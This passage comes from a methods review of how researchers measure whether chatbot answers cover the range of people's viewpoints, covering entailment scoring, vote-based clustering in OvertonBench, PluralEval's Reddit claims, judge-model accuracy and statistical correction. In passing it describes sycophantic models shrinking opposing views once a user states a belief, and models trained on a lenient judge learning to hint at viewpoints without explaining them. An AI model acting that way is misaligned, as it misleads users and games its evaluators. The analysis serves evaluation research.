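2. An entailment program compares each sentence of the comment with each value's explanation. It decides whether the sentence entails the explanation, contradicts it or does neither.
3. A value counts as covered if at least one sentence entails its explanation.
4. The score is the share of values covered, averaged over 3,132 situations.

Three sizes of Llama 2 covered 17% to 19% of the values on their own. In the proposed method, several small models trained on news and social media with different political leanings write comments, and the main model combines them. The method raised coverage to 29% and 36% for the two larger versions but lowered it to 15% for the smallest.

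These percentages depend heavily on the entailment program. With ChatGPT as the main model, the method covered 29% of the values according to the main program, which was trained to check facts, and 55% according to a second program. The ranking of the main models also changed. ChatGPT scored higher with the first program, but a model without ChatGPT's training as an assistant scored higher (65%) with the second. The method beat plain ChatGPT with both programs, so that comparison is fairly safe, but neither percentage is a good measure of how many values an answer contains.

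Five people also compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better reflected pluralistic values. They usually preferred the new method's answers, and agreed moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). This comparison can show which answer is broader, but not how much both leave out.

*VITAL* (2025) applies the same approach to health. Its Overton test has 1,649 situations with an average of 7.24 options each, selected from existing surveys and moral datasets, including Value Kaleidoscope. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026) still use the entailment test, and both use the same fact-checking program.

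Poole-Dayan, who led the work on OvertonBench, had also planned to use entailment, but concluded in January 2025, after trying to reproduce earlier results, that the technique was "fundamentally ill-suited" to the task. It failed on longer texts and could not handle sentences that made several claims. The team began using a language model to split every sentence into single claims, and considered training another model to find the relevant passages, but decided that neither was worth the effort.

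The rule that a single sentence must entail the whole explanation probably causes some of the trouble. Suppose the explanation is that a car ban could limit people's freedom by making it harder to visit relatives. An answer might have one sentence about some people losing their only way of getting around, and another about them seeing less of their families. Neither sentence entails the explanation on its own, even though the two together make the point.

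Long answers also give the program more chances to make a false match. If it wrongly matches 1% of sentences to a given value, and its errors are independent, a 10-sentence answer gets undeserved credit for that value about 10% of the time, and a 40-sentence answer about 33% of the time.

Better programs can reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot add considerations missing from the list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also object that Value Kaleidoscope is not grounded in data from real people. A model can therefore lose marks for omitting a value that hardly anyone would raise, but not for omitting one that many people would.

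### Groups of people who vote alike

For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, such as whether to tighten gun laws, and 45 concern wider values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents.

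For each question, participants first wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters. They then read answers from eight models and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten other people's opinions.

The first participants had no earlier opinions to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the political questions they used ten opinions from a pilot study. For the others they used eight written by a language model, so the model's output had a small influence on what people could agree or disagree about.

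The researchers adapted their clustering method from Polis, a platform for public consultations in which participants vote on one another's statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes the original method. Polis first reduces the votes to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. It then groups people with k-means, first into many small clusters and then into larger opinion groups. When new votes arrive, it starts from its previous result.

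That history seems to affect the number of groups. When the study recalculated the number from the final votes alone, the result matched Polis's number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The same votes could therefore produce a different number of viewpoints if people cast them in a different order.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises other objections to Polis. Polis fills in missing votes, which attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. It also uses principal component analysis, which is not designed for yes-or-no data, and ordinary clustering, which does not aim to represent all participants fairly.

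OvertonBench avoids the problem with missing votes by leaving them blank. Its method has these steps:

1. Record each vote as 1 (agree), −1 (disagree) or 0 (neutral).
2. Measure how far apart people are, using only statements that both have voted on.
3. Sort people into groups, up to a maximum number.
4. Find the person furthest from any group's centre. If the distance is above a threshold, start a new group there.
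5. Merge groups that are very similar.
6. Repeat until there is nothing left to split or merge.

People who vote on few statements have fewer chances to differ from others, so they would seem close to everybody. The researchers correct for this by multiplying a person's distances by √(all statements ÷ statements voted on). For someone who voted on 10 of 70 statements, the factor is √7, or about 2.6.

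This correction doesn't fill in the missing information. If two people each vote on 10 statements chosen at random from 70, they will have only 1.4 statements in common on average, and about one pair in five will have none. Comparing each person with the centre of a group helps because the centre combines many people's votes, but the position of someone who cast only ten votes is still uncertain.

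The method also has four settings: the maximum number of groups, two thresholds and the smallest group allowed. For each question, the researchers tried 54 combinations with five random starts each, or 270 runs in all. They kept the combination with the best silhouette score, which compares two distances for each person:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the person's average distance from others in the same group, and b is the average distance from people in the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means people are near the border between groups. The average across questions was 0.38, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe as moderate separation with some overlap. Because they picked the best result for each question, a typical run would have scored lower.

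The votes offer another check. People approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. They disapproved of 6% and 38%, respectively. This evidence is partly circular, because the program used the same votes to group people. But it didn't use who wrote each statement, so the grouping didn't guarantee that people would approve of statements from their own group. People also often approved of statements from other groups, so some groups may differ only in detail.

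### What the ratings showed

An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). This is stricter than the benchmark's formal definition, which requires only that a majority of the group feel represented. If three people in a group of five rate an answer 5 and the other two rate it 2, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.8, so the viewpoint does not count as covered.

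The eight models scored between about 0.35 and 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but only Gemma 3-27B, which scored lowest, differed reliably from the average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to 0.69. So nearly a third of the viewpoints were either missing from every model's answer or not represented well enough to satisfy the people who held them. All eight models came out by April 2025, and newer ones may do better.

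The ranking also depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions but the lowest weighted coverage on the others, and DeepSeek V3 had the opposite results.

Weighted coverage averaged 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models did. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. On gun control, seven of the models covered none of the six viewpoints. A low score can therefore mean that an answer leaves out people's views or that it mentions them in a way that doesn't satisfy them.

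With only 60 people per question, there is a 30% chance that nobody in the sample holds a viewpoint shared by 2% of the population. The participants were all English speakers living in the United States, although many of the questions came from people around the world.

Very small groups cause a different problem. On the universal basic income question, one of the six groups was a single person, about 1.7% of the participants. That person's rating determined a sixth of each model's coverage.

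OvertonBench also can't measure precision. Participants report whether an answer represents them, but nobody checks whether the rest of the answer represents anyone.

### Claims from Reddit discussions

PluralEval takes its viewpoints from what people have already written, so it needs no new survey. Mundada and colleagues collected about 1,200 Reddit threads in a dataset called WildSCOPE. The threads come from communities about economics, politics and everyday conduct. The everyday conduct community is AITA, where strangers judge whether someone has behaved badly.

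For each thread, PluralEval builds and uses a reference set in four steps:

1. Cut every comment into single opinions.
2. Cluster the opinions that express the same view.
3. Summarize each cluster, so that each summary becomes one viewpoint.
4. Have a judge model decide whether a chatbot's answer entails each summary.

Poole-Dayan's team started on the first step but abandoned it. This step handles comments that make several points, and a modern judge model can process a whole answer instead of one sentence at a time. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge's decisions matched people's 80% of the time. PluralEval can also measure precision because it compares texts.

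Mundada and colleagues' main finding is that coverage falls when users reveal their own beliefs, mostly because models leave out opposing views. They measured this only on threads with many contradictory opinions, so the effect may be smaller where people mostly agree. In a related test, GPT-4.1 correctly picked the more popular of two opinions from AITA 77.4% of the time when the question was neutral and 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief.

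One peer reviewer objected that this experiment measured coverage across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees only one. For example, if there are five possible reasons and a model gives a different one in each of five answers, its coverage is 1 for the whole set but 0.20 for any single answer.

Another reviewer asked for evidence that people would also see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this is hard to test, because a person would need to know all the viewpoints in the discussion to judge how many an answer covers. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view.

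PluralEval can estimate how popular a viewpoint is from Reddit votes, but the estimate is rough because a comment's score counts toward every opinion in it. If a comment with 300 votes says that a car ban would clean the air and quieten the streets, those votes count toward both opinions, even if most readers cared only about the air.

The reference set leaves out people who don't post in these communities and views that posters keep to themselves. A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. Their method would work on other collections of comments, though each would have its own gaps.

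Splitting comments into single opinions can also remove the connections between those opinions. For example, a commenter might accept that shops would lose trade but think cleaner air is worth it, which is a judgement about priorities. If PluralEval stores the two opinions separately, an answer can cover both without weighing one against the other.

### Mixtures of themes

Majer and colleagues tried to preserve such combinations by grouping whole texts. For each of 100 books, they used 1,500 Goodreads reviews written by 2017, before chatbots could have produced them. They built the groups from 1,000 of each book's reviews and kept the other 500 for comparison.

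1. Split the reviews into sentences and turn each sentence into an embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings with HDBSCAN. Each cluster is a theme, which the researchers call an "aspect". Sentences that fit no theme drop out.
3. Count how many of a review's sentences belong to each theme.
4. Use k-means to sort the reviews into five groups with similar counts. Each group is a "perspective".

Suppose one letter about the car ban has four sentences on trade and one on noise, and another has one on trade and four on noise. The letters cover the same themes, but this method would probably put them in different groups. It defines a viewpoint by how much emphasis each theme gets, which a list of claims cannot show.

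The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives, while the models' reviews covered 28.5% to 51.6%, depending on the model and prompt. When the models wrote as various invented people, their ranking on perspectives was the exact reverse of their ranking on themes.

| Model | Themes covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (a small version) | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
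| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

Majer and colleagues conclude from the low perspective scores that the models' diversity is "merely performative". They may be right, but their method could exaggerate the effect. It counts the sentences on each theme rather than their share of the review, so a long review and a short one with the same balance of themes can fall into different groups. If a model touches on nearly every theme in every review, its reviews may all fall into the same group. The perspective scores also varied a lot between books, so the smaller gaps in the last column mean little.

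Majer and colleagues tested whether the themes made sense by showing GPT-4.1 four sentences from one theme and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 succeeded 94.6% of the time when the four sentences were typical of their theme and the fifth came from a random theme. It succeeded 72.4% of the time when the four sentences were chosen at random from their theme and the fifth came from the most similar theme.

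This is good evidence that sentences in a theme share a topic, but weaker evidence that they share an opinion, because one theme mixed praise for a book with a complaint about it. The test covered only themes, while the most striking result concerns the five perspectives. No comparable check shows that readers would recognize these as different ways of seeing a book.

The researchers chose five groups in advance, so each perspective a model misses lowers its score by 20 percentage points. The method also leaves out the most unusual remarks, which fit no theme.

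### Should people's votes decide?

The best reason to use votes is that they show which differences matter to the people who hold the opinions. One resident may write "Ban cars, but let disabled drivers in" and another "No ban unless wheelchair users can still park". A program that compares wording might label the first a supporter of the ban and the second an opponent. If each approves of the other's statement, their votes show that they want much the same thing. Votes can also reveal a disagreement that an outsider would dismiss as a detail, such as whether the exemption should include taxis.

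Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that this makes the groups more faithful to people's views and fairer to participants than groups made by an external algorithm. It also keeps the known biases of language models out of the grouping. Otherwise, a model that cannot tell two opinions apart might merge them in the reference set and omit one from its answers, and the test would miss the omission.

Even with votes, an algorithm draws the boundaries between groups, and researchers choose its thresholds and its measure of success, so votes alone don't determine how many groups there are. Participants in OvertonBench never saw their groups, so they couldn't say whether a group combined two views they considered different.

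A more basic objection is that people can vote alike for different reasons. Suppose 15 residents support the car ban, ten for cleaner air and five for quieter streets. They approve of one another's statements, so the program puts them in one group. A chatbot's answer makes the case for clean air and never mentions noise. The ten give it 5 and the five give it 2. The average is exactly 4, so the viewpoint counts as covered, just as it would if all 15 had been satisfied.

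Conversely, someone who wants the ban may reject "Ban cars, because drivers are selfish" for its tone. Statements can also be up to 300 characters long, which is enough for several claims, and a single vote doesn't show which of them the voter accepts or rejects.

How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. If researchers want to know whether broad groups of people feel that a chatbot represents them, votes are a better basis than a fixed list or clustered sentences. If they want to know whether readers will learn the reasons behind each position, votes alone are not enough, but they could group people by votes and then use a codebook to list the reasons within each group. In the example, the answer would still cover the group that supports the ban, but it would get credit for only one of that group's two reasons.

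## How well do people and models agree in practice?

However researchers build a reference set of viewpoints, a person or a judge model still has to recognize those viewpoints in a text. Studies have tested both people and models on counting the opinions in a text and on deciding whether it contains a particular one.

### Counting opinions in a paragraph

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested counting directly in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a moderated debate website where users list arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five times in the style of related Reddit comments, using about 100 words per rewrite. A program then joined several rewrites into one paragraph, often including more than one rewrite of the same opinion. The reader had to count the distinct opinions in the paragraph, and the correct answer was the number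 of original Kialo opinions used to make it.

The table gives results for people and for four of the twelve models. The last three columns show results for two other tasks, described below.

| Reader | Exact count | Mean counting error | Right opinion | Right side | Majority side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
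| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |

In Nie and colleagues' study, people gave the exact count more often than any model did, but QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini both had a smaller mean error than people. When people were wrong, they missed by 1.8 opinions on average, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's claim that people beat every model by a clear margin therefore holds for exact counts but not for mean error.

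All twelve models failed on 47 of the 500 paragraphs. Of their 564 wrong answers on those paragraphs, 71.5% were higher than the count from Kialo's list, 24.6% were lower, and the rest weren't usable numbers. There is no matching breakdown of people's errors, so we can't tell whether models overcount more than people do.

### Is the debate site a fair standard?

The best argument for using Kialo's divisions is that people outside the benchmark team drew them. The benchmark's designers couldn't adjust the boundaries to make a model look good or bad, and every reader is scored against the same divisions.

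However, the instructions define an opinion as a "unique core stance", while the answer key counts separate reasons. Someone who took the instructions literally might answer "two" for any paragraph with arguments on both sides. This could explain some of the answers that were too low, but not the more common ones that were too high.

The rewrites may explain some of those. In one paragraph about school and mental health, eight rewrites came from four Kialo opinions, and four of the eight came from the opinion that schools force children to conform. One of these four adds that a daughter was bullied until she moved to online school, and another adds a mother's fear that teachers would stereotype a child with a label. Another of the paragraph's four opinions is also about bullying. A reader who answered "six" might have noticed reasons that GPT-4o had added.

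In a human check of 100 rewrites, the average score for fidelity to the original opinion was 4.92 out of 5. But the scoring guide allowed full marks for a rewrite with "appropriate elaboration", so a rewrite could add a reason and still get a 5.

Some of the Kialo opinions also overlap. One argument for preferring online video games to board games is that they have additional features, and another is that their stories are more involved, which is an example of an additional feature. Whether these count as one viewpoint or two depends on how specific the list is meant to be, as with "some people" and "some disabled people" in the car-ban debate.

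Kialo's divisions are therefore good enough for comparing readers with each other, but not for measuring how badly any of them count. People match the key only 44% of the time, either because they count poorly or because the key doesn't divide opinions as they would. Knowing how often the readers agreed with each other would help to settle this. If most of them gave the same "wrong" number for a paragraph, the problem would more likely be the key. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the readers agreed or how many people took part.

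### Finding the right opinion and the right side

People do much better when they have a list to choose from. In the matching task, the reader sees one rewrite and all the Kialo opinions on its topic, and picks the opinion the rewrite came from. People chose correctly 90.6% of the time, and the best model 85.4%. That model chose an opinion on the correct side slightly more often than people did (95.0% versus 94.3%).

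Many errors came from opinions that overlap. One rewrite argued that trophy hunting raises money for conservation and for local communities. The correct match was "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts", but the list also included "Trophy hunting benefits local communities", which a person could also defend.

Nie and colleagues conclude that models rarely confuse opposite sides. Their figures support this for the best model but not for GPT-4o, which chose the wrong opinion 25.2% of the time and the wrong side 18.8% of the time. In about three quarters of its errors, then, it chose an opinion from the opposite side. Some of these errors may be numbering mistakes, because the models had to answer with a position in a list numbered from zero, and an answer that is off by one can easily point to an opinion on the opposite side.

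The third task was to read a mixture of rewrites and say whether most were for or against the claim. People were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-4o, the best model, was right 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 contained a concession followed by a rebuttal. Several rewrites about legalizing cannabis, for example, conceded health risks or high taxes before arguing for legalization, and models often labelled them as opposed.

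That pattern is plausible, but Nie and colleagues don't say how many of the paragraphs that models got right also contained concessions. If the share was also about 59%, concessions wouldn't explain the failures. Whether they do matters for pluralism scores because chatbots often concede points, as in "Some traders fear for their sales, but the fear is exaggerated."

### Grouping by meaning

*How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a model count viewpoints. Models wrote opinions on statements about social norms and similar topics, and named the words that guided each opinion, such as "joy" or "teamwork". GPT-4 then grouped words with similar meanings, and the number of groups was the measure of diversity.

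Two annotators checked 1,159 groups and accepted 81% of them on average. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.64 if both accepted groups at the same rate. The annotators could catch over-merging by rejecting a group that mixed "joy" with "loyalty", but they couldn't catch over-splitting. If they approved one group for "joy" and another for "happiness", the check gave them no way to say that the two should be merged.

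Hayati and colleagues used the groups to compare people with GPT-4. On social norms, people's opinions in favour of a statement produced 9.2 groups on average and GPT-4's produced 8.1. That difference, about 11%, is smaller than the 19% of checked groups that annotators rejected. So the comparison is reliable only if GPT-4 made the same kinds of grouping error with both sets of opinions.

Later models seem better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports a check on 100 pairs of viewpoints that an embedding program had flagged as possible duplicates. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 93.0% of them and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 64.1%. Qwen3-14B, which agreed on 90.5%, then removed duplicates from the training data. Before this removal, 52% of the situations had at least one redundant viewpoint.

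### Deciding whether a text contains a viewpoint

Matching a whole text to a viewpoint is harder than comparing two sentences, because the text may only imply the viewpoint or mix it with others. Chen and Choi (2024) needed such matches in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* to test whether search systems find documents on different sides of a question. Most of their questions had just two opposing viewpoints, and each document was a passage of about 100 words.

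The researchers labelled 542 pairs of a document and a viewpoint themselves. On the 176 pairs that two people labelled, they agreed 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. The labellers had designed the task, and the viewpoints were simple, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good". Finer reasons would probably be harder to label consistently.

Several programs then tried to reproduce the human labels. F1 here is for the label "present".

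| Labeller | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A second person (176 pairs) | 85.2% | 65.8 |
| Entailment program (T5-11B) | 85.2% | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 with one example | 89.1% | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-4's labels | 87.6% | 62.2 |

The entailment program has the same accuracy as the second person but a far lower F1, and it found little more than a quarter of the viewpoints. Accuracy alone would have made the program look adequate, because only 16.8% of the documents contained the viewpoint in question, and a program that always answered "absent" would be right 83.2% of the time.

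GPT-4 did about as well as the second person, although the two scores come from different numbers of pairs. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one of these coders, but this doesn't show that it is accurate, because the coders often disagreed with each other.

PluralEval's judge agreed with people on 80% of 100 pairs, which is close to the 85.2% agreement between people in the previous study. Mundada and colleagues balanced the PluralEval sample so that half the pairs were matches, which makes chance agreement 50% and gives a kappa of 0.60. With only 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

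Mundada and colleagues told peer reviewers that most disagreements arose because the judge was lenient and accepted an opinion on the same topic that differed slightly from the one on the list. For example, if the listed viewpoint is that shops would lose customers under a car ban, a lenient judge might accept "local businesses would need to adapt".

### How a poor judge can produce a good ranking

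A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly if its errors largely cancel out. This nearly happened in the totals for the trained Mistral model, which Chen and Choi chose as their judge. Their published figures imply that people found the viewpoint in 91 of the 542 pairs and the judge found it in 86, but they agreed on only 55 of these. The judge missed 36 pairs in which people found the viewpoint and counted 31 in which they did not.

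The judge's misses and false reports cancelled out only because the viewpoints were rare. It found about 60% of the viewpoints that were present and wrongly reported about 7% of those that weren't. If it had the same error rates on two chatbots with true coverage of 0.50 and 0.30, it would score them 0.34 and 0.23. Both scores are too low and the gap between them is smaller by nearly half, but the chatbot with higher coverage still scores higher.

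Random errors could reverse that order in a small test. If the errors are independent, the weaker chatbot would tie or outscore the stronger one about 9% of the time with 50 checks per chatbot, and almost never with 1,000. Researchers who only want to rank models can therefore tolerate a lot of random error if they have enough answers.

Errors that favour one model make comparisons between models unreliable. Collecting more answers won't fix this, because a judge that misreads one model's habitual phrasing will keep misreading it.

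### When leniency does not cancel out

Mundada and colleagues argue that their judge's leniency doesn't affect comparisons, because it applies to every model they tested. This holds if the judge wrongly credits each model with the same share of the viewpoints that model missed. If that share is 20%, a model with a true coverage of 0.60 scores 0.68 and one with 0.40 scores 0.52, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same.

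A lenient judge can favor one model over another even when it applies the same standard to both, because it gives undeserved credit only for remarks that come close to a listed viewpoint, and some models write more of these than others. Suppose model A clearly explains three of the five reasons in the car-ban debate and mentions nothing related to the other two. Model B explains two and makes vague remarks that touch on the other three, such as "planners should think about everyone's needs". A strict judge gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, while a judge that accepts every near miss gives A 0.60 and B 1.00.

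Longer and more general answers probably contain more near misses, so a lenient judge will tend to favour them. This is a particular risk when developers train a model on the judge's score, because the model can learn to hint at many viewpoints without explaining any of them.

Leniency could also affect PluralEval's main finding, that answers cover fewer viewpoints after a user reveals a belief. A sycophantic model may reduce an opposing argument to a passing remark. If the judge still counts that remark as a viewpoint, the measured drop will be smaller than the real one. Such leniency would more likely understate the effect than create it, so the finding seems fairly reliable. The researchers could check this by comparing how often people overrule the judge with and without the stated belief.

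### A judge that predicts people's ratings

For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to predict how participants rated each answer, from 1 to 5, for how well it represented them. For each prediction, they gave it the opinion the person had written and the person's ratings of the other seven models' answers to the same question. They ran it three times and averaged the results, but only for the 15 political questions.

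The judge's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other seven ratings, without reading the new answer, gave an error of 0.70. Most of the judge's accuracy could therefore come from the person's tendency to give high or low ratings on a question, rather than from the content of the answer.

A viewpoint is covered if its average rating is at least 4, so a small error by the judge near that cut-off can change the result. If five people rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint isn't covered. If the judge predicts a 4 for the last person, the average rises to 4 and the viewpoint counts as covered.

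Poole-Dayan and colleagues nevertheless report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between models' scores from human ratings and their scores with the judge. (The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.) This figure is misleading as evidence that the judge ranks models well. The researchers replaced the human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which stay in the same order whatever the judge does. A judge that put each model in a random position would average 0.84 on this test.

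The published scores allow a harder comparison, between people's ranking of all eight models and the judge's.

| Model | Score from people | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
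| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement, because the judge overrates it by 0.10 and moves it from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The human ranking is also uncertain, since only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed reliably from the average on these questions, so a second group of people might not have reproduced that ranking either.

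Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter, to pick a few promising versions of a model for people to rate. Three of the judge's top four models were also in people's top four, but only one of its top two was in people's top two. A developer using it this way would need a fairly long shortlist to avoid dropping models that people would rate highly.

They also used the judge to score three newer models: Grok-4 (0.348), GPT-5.1 (0.327) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.188). They list these scores next to the older models' scores, which appear to come from people. An error like the one for Claude would be enough to move Grok-4 from near the top of that list to near the bottom.

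The judge's errors also differed by the rater's political party, although party explained only about 0.15% of the variation. The researchers found no reliable difference by sex or ethnicity.

Other researchers have since used the benchmark without human raters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes its test as an "adjusted version" of OvertonBench, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge and scores for both the political questions and the wider ones about values. Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 after training, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model when told to give several viewpoints. This improvement is about as large as the original judge's error on Claude, though it may well be real. The original validation can't show whether it is, because it covered a different judge and only the political questions.

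### Can a model replace a human coder?

People also disagree with each other, so a judge model should be expected to agree with the coders as well as another coder would, not to match every human label. Chen and Choi made this comparison with another coder informally when they scored a second person alongside GPT-4.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a formal version in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample of texts. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each text, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the others' labels. Ties count for both. The researcher repeats this for each person. The model passes if it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of them.

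The model is much cheaper than Sam, so it doesn't have to be better. The researcher chooses an allowance in advance and tests whether the model falls short of Sam by less than that. Suppose that, on 100 answers about the car ban, the model is closer to the other coders on 10, Sam is closer on 14 and they tie on 76. The model is at least as close on 86% of the answers and Sam on 90%, a shortfall of 4 points. The model clearly passes with an allowance of 20 points but fails with an allowance of 10, because a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a 10-point shortfall.

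This is a better test than a single percentage of agreement, but it has limits for pluralism scores. When coders disagree a lot, the standard is low, so a model can pass without being accurate. If the other coders all miss a shopkeeper's point, a model scores better by missing it too. A model that passes on a mixture of answers may still misjudge one chatbot's answers, as Gemini did with Claude's.

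It also doesn't suit OvertonBench, where each person reports whether an answer represents them. A second coder couldn't report that for them, so there is nobody to compare the judge with.

None of the judges in these studies is a leading model of late 2026, and current models may well do better. Some evidence for this comes from the near-perfect match with the Washington Post's labels and from the expert's preference for Claude Opus 4.8's labels over human ones on teachers' messages. But the first task involved only two sides and short answers, and the second didn't test whether a chatbot's answer contains a given viewpoint. A better model also can't resolve a boundary that the codebook leaves unclear, because if two people disagree about whether a vague remark counts, the model can agree with only one of them.

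### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between an imperfect judge and an expensive human study. They can have the judge label everything and people label a random sample, then use the sample to estimate the judge's average error:

corrected coverage = judge's coverage on all checks − (judge's coverage on the sample − people's coverage on the sample)

Statisticians call a general form of this method prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge makes 2,000 checks for each of two chatbots, deciding each time whether one answer contains one viewpoint. People then repeat 200 randomly chosen checks for each chatbot.

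| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 2,000 checks | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Judge, sample of 200 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| People, same sample | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Judge's excess | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Corrected coverage | 0.48 | 0.53 |

A led by 0.05 on the judge's scores, but B leads by 0.05 after correction. The judge scored both chatbots too high, A by much more than B. A single correction calculated from the pooled samples would have lowered both scores equally and left the ranking wrong, so each chatbot needs its own sample.

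The corrected scores are still uncertain. Suppose the judge was too lenient on 30 of A's sampled checks and too strict on 6, and too lenient on 10 of B's and too strict on 6. If the checks are independent, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.02 to 0.12. If the lead stayed at 0.05, researchers would need nearly 400 human labels per chatbot to be confident that B is ahead.

With only the 400 human labels, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.12. Although the judge's labels were misleading on their own, adding them narrows the interval by about 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

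The sample has to represent ordinary answers. Mundada and colleagues balanced matches and non-matches in their 100 pairs, but real answers may contain far fewer matches, so the pairs would need reweighting.

The correction also treats the human labels as correct, so it depends on the rules people followed. Suppose 20 of the 30 checks on which the judge was too lenient with A involved viewpoints that the answer mentioned only to dismiss. If the codebook counted those viewpoints as present, the human-labeled coverage of A's sample would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, and A's corrected coverage would be 0.58. If B's answers contained no such dismissals, A would again have higher corrected coverage than B.

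## How does splitting or merging viewpoints change a pluralism score?

A researcher can change a pluralism score by merging two viewpoints in the reference set or splitting one, even if the answers, the coders and the judge stay the same. The direction and size of the change follow from the definition of coverage.

### One merger at a time

If an answer covers c of the K viewpoints in a reference set, its coverage is c/K. Merging two viewpoints reduces the set to K − 1, and the new score depends on which two the researcher merges.

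- If the answer covers both, the list loses a covered viewpoint and coverage becomes (c − 1)/(K − 1). That is a fall of (K − c) ÷ (K(K − 1)), or no change if the answer covers the whole list.
- If the answer covers neither, the list loses an uncovered viewpoint and coverage becomes c/(K − 1). That is a rise of c ÷ (K(K − 1)), or no change if the answer covers nothing.
- If the answer covers only one of the two, the result depends on the matching rule. Where any part of the merged viewpoint is enough, coverage rises to c/(K − 1). Where the answer must contain every part, it falls to (c − 1)/(K − 1).

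If an answer covers 4 of 10 viewpoints, merging two covered ones lowers its score from 0.40 to 0.33, and merging two uncovered ones raises it to 0.44. Splitting a viewpoint reverses these effects.

If the researcher picks the pair to merge at random, the score rises by an average of c(K − c) ÷ (K(K − 1)²) when any part is enough, and falls by the same amount when every part is required. For a score of 4 out of 10, the average change is about 0.03 in either direction. Whether a coarser list raises or lowers scores on average therefore depends on the matching rule.

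Repeated splitting can have a much larger effect. Answer A, which makes all five claims for the car ban, covers two reasons out of five. If the reference set listed Health in ten wordings and the judge credited A with all of them, A would cover 11 viewpoints out of 14. Its coverage would rise from 0.40 to 0.79, although it still gives no reason against the ban.

Weighted coverage is steadier, as long as each person belongs to one viewpoint. Merging two viewpoints adds their shares together, so the total stays the same if the answer covers both or neither. If the answer covers only one, the total rises by the uncovered viewpoint's share when covering any part of the merged viewpoint is enough, and falls by the covered viewpoint's share when every part is required.

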